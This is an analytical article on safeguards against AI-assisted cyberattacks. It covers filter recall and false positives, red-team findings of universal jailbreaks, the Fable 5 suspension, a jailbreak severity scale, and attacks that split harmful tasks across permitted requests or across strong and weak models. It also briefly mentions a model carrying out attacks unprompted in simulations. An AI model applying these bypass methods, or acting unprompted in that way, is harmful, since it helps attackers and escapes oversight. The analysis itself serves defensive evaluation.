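| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

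The cost saving is the most solid result. The older design added roughly a quarter to the cost of running the model, while the newest adds less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row rests on a single serious bypass in about 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four, so some of the difference could be luck. The paper also reports that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system that puts a small classifier in front of a larger one, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

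Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the new design.

Besides saving money, the probe made mistakes that overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other. Combining the two kinds worked better than using either alone. This is direct evidence for the developers' claim that layers can add protection, at least when they use different information. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

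A cyber filter will probably have a refusal rate above 0.05%, because programming is among the most common uses of chatbots and much of it comes close to security work, whereas few people ask anything that resembles a question about nerve agents. Anthropic calls Fable 5's classifiers an extension of its earlier ones and reports that they had a fallback rate of under 5% at launch. That is not a cyber false-positive rate, because it counts whole sessions, which can contain many requests, and also covers suspected attempts to copy the model as well as biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 handed most requests to a fallback model. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

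### What share of harmful requests the filter catches

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a filter catches. OpenAI measured it for the combined stages of GPT-5.6's filter, and the filter did clearly worse on cybersecurity than on biology:

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 80.6% | 94.8% |
| Prompts | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| Responses | 79.8% | 89.7% |

OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, using borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real traffic, cases from its own investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in practice. Experts in each field checked the examples. A filter that misses a fifth of these cases would probably miss a smaller share of the crude requests that make up some of real misuse, but it could miss more than a fifth once attackers adapt to it. The 80.6% is therefore most useful for comparing cyber with biology, or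 one version of the filter with the next. The comparison between fields also assumes that the two sets of examples are about equally hard.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the three rows relate, but the overall figure is higher than the other two, so a case presumably counts as caught if the filter flags either the prompt or the response. If so, checking responses alone catches 79.8% of cyber cases, and checking prompts as well adds only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points in biology. If the two cyber checks' mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 95% of cases.

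One possible explanation is that in hard cyber cases, both the prompt and the response are ambiguous. A biology prompt can be vague while the response names a dangerous agent, or the other way round, so checking both helps. But when someone asks for a proof of concept and receives one, neither the prompt nor the response shows whose software it is for.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept the same stages and reports that the reasoning monitor performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. It made the same comparison for GPT-5.6. The monitor seems to have stayed at much the same level over two launches while the models it monitors became more capable, although harder test cases could be masking some improvement. OpenAI did change other parts of the system. It trained Astra on more realistic agent tasks and gave it a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, in which it refuses most dual-use work.

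Recall also depends heavily on who chooses the test cases. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI's own biology figure for the same model was 94.8%. The two tests used different requests and, very likely, different standards for what should be refused, so the results don't contradict each other. There is no obvious reason why a cyber figure would vary less between testers.

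### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

A filter can catch most malicious requests even when most of the requests it blocks are legitimate. This example uses 1,000,000 cyber requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious, and a filter that has GPT-5.6's measured recall of 80.6% and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. The 0.1% and 1% figures are assumptions for illustration. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate alongside its recall figures.

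The filter catches 806 malicious requests and misses 194. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, or 1%. Only about 7% of the 10,796 blocked requests are malicious, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. At that ratio, even a 1% error rate on legitimate requests produces more blocks than there are malicious requests.

The filter still stops four in five malicious requests, but a single block is weak evidence that a user is malicious. A developer who banned accounts after one block would mostly ban innocent people.

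Better recall helps little. If the filter caught all 1,000 malicious requests, about 9% of its blocks would be correct. To make half of them correct at the original recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.08%. The mix of users matters as much. If 1% of requests were malicious instead of 0.1%, about 45% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. This is one advantage of a lightweight first stage, which removes most of the harmless traffic so that harmful requests make up a larger share of what reaches the careful stage.

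A developer can also move the threshold, the score at which the filter blocks an exchange. With a lower threshold, the filter blocks more exchanges. The middle row of the table below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented rates for the same million requests.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
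|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 600 | 1,998 | 23% |
| Middle | 80.6% | 1% | 806 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one blocks about 39 more legitimate requests for each extra malicious request caught. Moving from the middle to the low threshold blocks about 280 more. This number rises because the filter catches the most obvious malicious requests first, and the remaining ones look increasingly like legitimate requests.

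Sharma and colleagues first limited how many harmless requests the system could refuse, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the refusal rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. A developer more worried about missing attacks than losing customers could fix the recall first instead. Neither method determines how many blocked defenders are acceptable for each attacker stopped.

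SecureBio's test shows a similar trade-off between two real systems. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also failed to allow 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The two models differed in more than the threshold, so a better filter might have refused more of the requests it should without allowing fewer harmless ones.

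OpenAI's closest public measure of how much its cybersecurity safeguards hinder defenders is a test of how much useful defensive work its models complete. OpenAI ran the test with ordinary safeguards and again with Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed much the same pattern.

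The ordinary safeguards therefore block nearly all proof-of-concept work by defenders without vetted access. The 1% false-positive rate in the example could still be about right as an average over all cyber requests, because most of them are far from what the policy restricts. But classifier error explains little of the loss on these tasks. OpenAI's policy deliberately reserves much of this work for vetted users, so a more accurate classifier would still block it.

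## Testing the filter and grading the bypasses found

OpenAI measured its filter's recall on a fixed set of examples, but an attacker can see that the filter has blocked him and try something else. Developers therefore also use *red-teaming*, in which people or other AI systems try to get past the filter, so that the developer can fix its weaknesses before criminals find them.

### What testers can see

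OpenAI gave the people who tested GPT-5.6 much more information than an attacker gets through the ordinary product, who sees only the model's answers and has to guess why a request failed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had the policy wording, live classifier feedback and the safety reasoner's written reasoning. Four private red-teaming organisations, which started on 3 June 2026 and worked for over a month, also saw the reasoning and the classifiers' labels. Security testers call this grey-box access because it lies between an outsider's view and full knowledge of the system.

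The extra information lets testers work faster than attackers could. They need this advantage because a red team has weeks, while attackers have as long as the model is available. There are also far more attackers. Suppose each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Ten testers working under the same conditions would together have about a 1% chance of finding one. Among 5,000 outsiders, about five would succeed, and any of them could post the jailbreak online for the rest.

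The time a red team needs is therefore a poor estimate of the time an attacker needs. It is probably too short for a single outsider, who lacks the policy and the feedback, but it may be too long for outsiders as a group. It is more useful for comparing two filters, if the testers have the same access and experience both times.

OpenAI's private testers have worked on several of its launches and build on what they learned about its policies and safeguards. If they break a new filter as quickly as the old one, the new filter may still be better, because the testers have also improved. If they fail to break it, their experience makes that failure stronger evidence that the filter is robust.

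### What counts as a successful bypass

OpenAI already expects some prohibited answers to get through, so a tester who gets one has shown little. For GPT-5.6, it asked the private organisations to look for universal jailbreaks, which had to produce prohibited output on several test requests. Graders checked the output against written criteria. OpenAI treated this as a first screening, then tried the jailbreaks on long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it most wants to block attacks of that kind.

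The long tasks also test whether the model can still do useful work after a jailbreak succeeds. A jailbreak can make the model comply but leave its output unusable, for instance by surrounding the task with so many odd instructions that the model loses track of it. An attacker gains little if the model agrees to write an exploit but produces one that doesn't run.

Bypasses are easier to grade in cybersecurity than in biology, because a computer can often check whether an exploit works, whereas a grader has to judge whether a biology answer would help someone in a laboratory. OpenAI used CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks an attacker could solve with the model while getting past every safeguard over hundreds of steps. An attack scores badly if the filter stops it or if it gets through but leaves the model less able to solve the tasks.

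OpenAI used this test on the best universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Setup | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched on, after fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, so OpenAI could not rely on a loss of skill to limit what an attacker achieved. Most of the protection came from blocking, which removed nearly 90% of what the attacker could otherwise have achieved, even before the fixes. The rest was still serious because it consisted of complete tasks rather than isolated sentences.

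The fall to 0% is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this attack, but weaker evidence that a new attack would fail, since the developers knew exactly what they were repairing. A test can also miss an attack that rarely works, especially with few attempts. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a test of 300 tasks will show no successes about one time in twenty.

### How long skilled people need

AISI's tests of several generations of models give some idea of how quickly filters are improving. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took forty times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The finding covers only certain categories of malicious request, so it does not show that cyber filters improved as much.

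The cyber results since then have been less encouraging. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Even if a criminal group without AISI's skills needed several times as long, that would be a modest obstacle for a group that expects to use the jailbreak for months.

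OpenAI added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 and spent far more on testing, yet AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model complete long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. According to OpenAI, they also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

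These times don't show whether GPT-5.6's filter was harder to break than GPT-5.5's. "Within hours" could mean less than six hours or much more, and the testers had already practised on OpenAI's earlier system. The results do show that a skilled team with inside information could still break the filter despite its added layers. They are stronger evidence for the critics' claim that filters can be broken than for their claim that breaking one is easy, because few attackers are as skilled as the testers and none should have the same access.

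Attackers may not need that skill if software can replace it. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert does the difficult work once, when building the tool, and anyone who later obtains it can use computing time instead of months of practice.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which reports FAR.AI's July 2026 test, estimated what it would cost an attacker to make each model help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol held up in that test. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a filter can resist a capable outsider on a limited budget and still fail against a government team that, unlike an attacker, can see how it makes each decision. AISI also tested the filter repeatedly, and OpenAI had worked on the resulting jailbreaks by the time it launched the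 model.

The comparison between products may be the more useful finding for someone choosing a model. An attacker who can make do with Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which FAR.AI broke cheaply, has no reason to spend more to break Sol.

### What a large automated search shows

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. A GPU-hour here is one hour on an A100, a chip that data centres use to run AI models, so the search would take a thousand of these chips about a month.

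The figure measures the effort OpenAI put into its search, not the effort an attacker would need. AISI's testers, working by hand or with their own tools, found universal jailbreaks in hours. OpenAI's search evidently missed attacks that skilled people could find, or found them in a form that OpenAI's fixes did not cover. When a large search finds little, the result is reassuring only about the kinds of attack the search could try.

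Automated search is most useful for work that people find tedious, such as rerunning every old jailbreak after each change to the filter and trying thousands of variations of an attack that OpenAI believes it has fixed. OpenAI says it will keep the search running for as long as it offers the model. Continued testing matters because a change that fixes one weakness can create another, and human testers can't redo all their tests after every change.

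In a November 2026 case study on *monitors*, the automated systems that watch what a model does, AISI found that the choice of attacks in an evaluation can undermine the claim that a monitor is reliable. The same problem affects filters. A developer will get a high score if it tests only weak attacks, or strong ones it has already learned to stop.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI put more effort into training refusals for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber capability level it calls Critical. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and so failed almost five times as often.

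The comparison probably favours the newer model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI designed the fixed prompts for its jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, and attacker models wrote them with instructions to get past GPT models. The card describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected.

To guard against training Astra to the test, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker model whose prompts it had not used in training, so Astra could not do well on those merely by recognising a familiar style. The improvement is therefore more likely to carry over to other attacks. The other bias remains, because nobody had yet tuned the prompts against Astra.

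A second test is fairer in this respect. Attackers converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. OpenAI gives them a set number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers that differed considerably from those in its training.

A refusal rate that sounds high for a single request can offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. If Astra withstood each attempt 91.5% of the time and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time, and at least one of 50 about 99% of the time. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower.

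Both tests leave out the classifiers and measure only the model's own refusals. Other tests covered the complete system, and the results depended on who did the testing:

| Model | Testers | What they could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Policy wording, safety reasoner's reasoning, live classifier labels | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | Safety reasoner's reasoning, live classifier labels | Weaknesses that OpenAI says it fixed before launch |
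| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | Feedback on blocking decisions at different stages | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own red team | Astra's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, in much of the work | New jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits |

OpenAI screened jailbreaks of Astra with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model develops exploits from known vulnerabilities. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI then checked how much skill the jailbroken model kept. None of the private organisations' attacks qualified, which is encouraging because the attackers already knew OpenAI's systems.

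OpenAI's own team, which had information that outsiders lack, found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI says it has since taken measures against them. The jailbreaks reported before launch no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, nor did systematic variations on established attacks. Astra's filter was therefore good at stopping known attacks and close variations on them but less good at stopping new ones, which is roughly what one would expect after a round of repairs.

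OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated search on Astra. This figure is not comparable to the 700,000 for GPT-5.6, because it covers only part of the search and leaves out the computing used by the attacker models. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing.

There is little outside evidence on Astra's filter. AISI's list of red-team posts, which runs to 23 November 2026, includes no jailbreak test of it. The one post on Astra, from September, is about attacks the model carried out unprompted in simulations. Until AISI or another independent group publishes results, the case that Astra resists misuse better than GPT-5.6 rests on tests by OpenAI and by testers it invited.

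### The suspension of Fable 5

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was more about how serious a bypass was than whether one existed. Through prompting, Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's account alarmed the Trump administration, which imposed the export controls on 12 June.

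The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American companies, some of which used the models for defence.

The administration presented the controls as temporary. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw them as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix it and return Fable to general release. There was a case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and someone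 had bypassed the safeguards within three days. Officials also had no agreed scale for grading the bypass.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had not given access to any special capability. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. An attacker could therefore have got these particular results from other models without a jailbreak.

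This is strong evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what they could have obtained. To find the limit of the technique, a tester would have to use it on code with flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. If it failed to find them, the bypass would be as harmless as Anthropic says, but if it succeeded, the report would contain only easy flaws because those were the first ones anybody looked for. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

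Anthropic classes jailbreaks as universal, narrow or minor. Minor ones let through only requests that are probably harmless anyway, and Anthropic put every reported bypass of Fable 5 in that group. This is plausible because the filter's safety margin blocks a lot of harmless work, so many bypasses will reach only that work. But the margin also makes it easy for a developer to call any embarrassing result minor, unless outsiders can check what the jailbreak gives access to.

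Anthropic considered the bypass harmless but worked with the government on the stricter classifier described earlier. Anthropic says the answers in the fewer than 1% of cases that get past it may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt, not the model's capabilities. Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities, so someone who asks about them differently may still get an answer.

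If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the new classifier added almost no security and made the model worse for programmers. In that case, it looks more like a concession to get the controls lifted than a response to the risk. CyberScoop describes an agreement with the Commerce Department to release the models with new guardrails and classifiers. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

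Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In that statement, he did not assess the severity of the bypass. Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers held that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why their own department needed to keep the model offline for more than two weeks.

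Among outside experts, Schneier criticised the filter for being bypassed so quickly, and Moussouris criticised the repaired version for getting in the way of defenders. Both criticisms can be true, since a filter can be easy to bypass for someone who makes an effort and still hinder honest users who don't.

The suspension also led Anthropic to open a programme for reporting jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected developers. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks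 from their disclosure programmes.

Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. If officials had tested Fable 5 this way, they might have found Amazon's technique themselves, but they would still have needed a way to decide whether it mattered.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic admitted after the suspension that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

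Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble in practice:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models give the same help | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
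| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

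Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model's output supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting AI models. If the jailbroken model produces twenty possible flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the capability gain score goes down because the attacker still has to provide the expertise. A jailbreak might give excellent hacking help but require a prompting specialist to use it.

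The sum of the four scores sets the initial level. If the score for capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is. Reviewers may raise the initial level if the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

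Anthropic's Log4Shell example also shows how the axes combine. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, but the technique would have scored zero for breadth if it worked only for this flaw. The other two scores would have depended on how hard the technique was to find and use. A short prompt already circulating online would have scored high on both, while a technique that took a specialist months to find and many tries to use would have scored low.

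A narrow, secret technique might therefore have received a fairly low total, even though Log4Shell affected software in use all over the world. The right to raise the level covers this case. Anthropic's first example of a reason to raise it is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

If someone used the same jailbreak on the same model today, the capability gain would be zero and the scoring would stop at CJS-0, whatever the other three scores were.

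By this standard, the bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would have scored at or near the bottom, if Amazon's flaws show the full extent of what it could do. That condition matters because the score for capability gain depends on what testers have tried. If they demonstrate a jailbreak only on easy flaws, it will look harmless even if it would also work on hard ones. A government that relied on the scale would want the scorer to try the jailbreak on hard flaws before grading it.

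Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. One that gives a small gain but is public and effortless can match one that gives expert-level help but is secret and laborious. The first needs a quick repair because anyone could already be using it, while the second leaves more time but could do much more damage if it leaked. A developer or an official would therefore need to see the four scores as well as the single level.

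Discoverability also depends on whether researchers publish the jailbreaks they report. A technique scores zero while the researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score on the day she publishes it. This reflects the danger accurately, but it gives developers a reason to prefer that researchers stay silent, which leaves users with less information about how well the filter works. Publishing on an agreed date is a reasonable compromise, as long as the developer does not keep postponing it.

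The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry has used for two decades to rate security flaws. The comparison is useful partly because it shows how the two problems differ. A software flaw usually affects known versions of one program and is removed by a patch, whereas a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a new classifier may block only the reported form. Anthropic partly accounts for this by letting reviewers raise the level when a fix isn't likely soon.

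The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. OpenAI said in September that it was working with other companies on a common rating, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, proposed its own. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, likens the Forum's rating to the software industry's system and lists much the same criteria: what the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easily someone can use it.

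A common scale could have settled the argument in June only if both sides had also trusted the scorer. Anthropic's draft names no independent scorer, and a developer has an obvious interest in giving low scores to bypasses of its own model. Capability gain is the easiest axis for outsiders to check. Anyone with the details of a bypass can give the same task to other available models and see whether they can do it, as Anthropic did with Amazon's report.

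## Splitting a harmful task into permitted requests

The severity scale grades jailbreaks, in which a filter allows something that the policy prohibits. An attacker who splits up a task may not need a jailbreak. Suppose a harmful task requires three pieces, each of which has many ordinary uses. The attacker asks for each piece in a separate conversation on a different day, then assembles them on his own computer. The filter correctly allows all three requests, because the policy permits each one.

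Even a perfectly accurate filter would make the same three decisions, because this attacker sends no prohibited requests. The developer could change the policy to prohibit A, but that would also block everyone who wants A for an ordinary reason. If 100,000 people ask for A in a month and five of them plan to combine it with B and C, the new rule would block about 20,000 honest users for each attacker.

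The attacker needs every piece, so the developer can stop the plan by refusing just one, and can choose the piece that honest users need least. If hardly anyone but attackers wants that piece, refusing it affects few honest users. Splitting the task therefore works best when all the pieces are common requests, or when the attacker can get the rare piece somewhere else.

### The formal argument

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack a mosaic prompt. It describes a prohibited text *w* as several expressions combined by a structure *S*: *w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ). A filter can check that each expression is permitted but not what they form together, because the user can request each one in a separate conversation and only the user knows the structure.

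In its extreme form, the argument applies to almost any filter. If a filter permits just two different outputs, a model that follows instructions well enough could use them to convey any text one bit at a time. Such a filter therefore can't guarantee that a given text won't get through. The method is impractical, though, because a page of 3,000 characters would take about 24,000 requests, and the filter would have to miss the instructions in every one.

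The ordinary version is more practical, but as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the user has to know the task's structure and what to ask for. A model that will print any letter can in a sense be used to produce any text, but someone who can request the right letters in the right order already has the text. Similarly, a novice who doesn't realise that the task needs B won't ask for it. Unless a model will also supply the plan, splitting mostly helps people who can plan an attack but lack the time or skill for some of its parts.

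A later paper made the idea measurable. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, point out that testers score a jailbreak as a success or a failure, depending on whether the model gave a prohibited answer. Someone who splits a task learns a little from each of several permitted answers, so the score has to allow for degrees. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the attacker's confidence in the right answer before the attack (*p*) and after it (*q*):

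leakage = *q* × log(*q*/*p*)

With natural logarithms, an attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% scores 1.98. An attacker whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident, but scores only 0.02 because they still don't know the answer.

In one experiment, a small model wrote harmless-looking subquestions, put them to a larger model that had a filter on its inputs and outputs, and worked out the answer to the original question from the replies. The original questions concerned biology and chemistry, and the filter flagged all of them when they were submitted whole. With Mistral-7B as the small model, splitting scored 0.95 on the biology questions, while an automated jailbreak scored 0.43. The filter flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per splitting attack, compared with 1.15 per jailbreak attack. Splitting did better than the jailbreak in all four comparisons,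 though in one of them the difference could have been chance.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a defence with a guaranteed limit on leakage must make the model less useful. If each answer may leak at most ε, then *k* answers may leak up to *k*ε, plus an allowance for answers that reveal more together than separately. The developer must therefore divide the total limit among all the requests a user might make. Their sample defence keeps each answer within its share by withholding answers at random. Suppose the worst single answer leaks 0.5 and the developer wants to keep the total below 0.5 over 100 requests. Ignoring the extra allowance, each request may leak 0.005, so the defence can release only one answer in a hundred, and honest users who ask about the same topics lose 99% of the benefit.

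No developer promises a limit this strict. It has to hold against the most revealing questions anyone could ask, and the calculation assumes that the defence has no information about earlier conversations. The proof shows that guaranteed protection takes away much of the benefit to honest users, but it doesn't show how much they would lose under partial protection. Another bound in the paper, which matters more for cybersecurity, implies that honest users can keep most of the benefit if they want to know different things from attackers. That condition fails for a defender who needs a proof of concept, because the attacker wants the same thing.

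### Combining a strong model with a weak one

If the filtered model refuses to provide C, the attacker can try another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks combine a hard part that is harmless with an easy part that is harmful. A strong model with good refusal training will do the hard part, and a weak open-weight model that couldn't do the hard part can do the easy one and won't refuse.

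They tested this on 300 requests for code that does a useful job but contains a deliberate flaw. The strong model wrote the code without hearing about the flaw, and the weak model then edited it. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, never produced the flawed code when asked for it. The results for three weak models were:

| Weak model | Success when asked directly | Success when editing Claude 3 Opus's code |
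|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The benefit of adding the strong model depended heavily on which weak model it was paired with. Llama 2 went from useless to fairly effective, but Mixtral improved by only six percentage points. Splitting the task without a second model didn't help much. When the weak models did both parts themselves, Llama 2 reached 3.3%, and the other two did worse than when asked directly.

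Some tasks don't clearly divide into a hard part and a harmful part. For these, the weak model generated related harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%, while Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on 1.5%.

These figures are rough, because Claude 3 Opus wrote the test tasks and GPT-4 judged whether the resulting code would work. The models are also old, and a short script is far from a complete attack. The comparisons between setups are more reliable than the absolute rates, because GPT-4 judged every setup in the same way, and grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 2% to 43%.

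Claude 3 Opus wrote only ordinary code in these tasks, so a developer who tested it alone would conclude, correctly in a narrow sense, that it was safe. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to test combinations of models and to repeat the tests when new models appear. They also argue that this kind of misuse would continue even if jailbreaking became impossible. That seems correct, because the harmful step takes place on a model that the strong model's developer neither runs nor monitors.

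### How well splitting works against stronger refusals

To measure how much splitting a task helps an attacker, a tester needs questions that weak models can't answer and strong models refuse to answer. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that existing collections didn't meet this requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the collection that Glukhov and colleagues had used, so an attacker would have no reason to split them.

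Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 harder and more harmful questions. They kept those that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several strong, compliant models answered the same way. This left fifty biology questions and some cybersecurity questions. The success rates below are for the biology questions. Each attack could query the strong model twelve times per question, and the last column is for their improved version of splitting.

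| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

For the first three models, an attacker had little reason to prefer splitting to a good jailbreak. GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks much better than the others, but splitting still got the right answer from it about half the time. If that pattern holds for newer models, attackers will turn to splitting as developers make models more resistant to jailbreaks.

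The 50.6% figure for GPT-5 overstates the real gain, because someone guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time. GPT-5 also refused about half of the smaller requests, so the attacker had not made all of them look harmless. Brown and colleagues found that splitting made the final answers less accurate on questions that a model was willing to answer directly.

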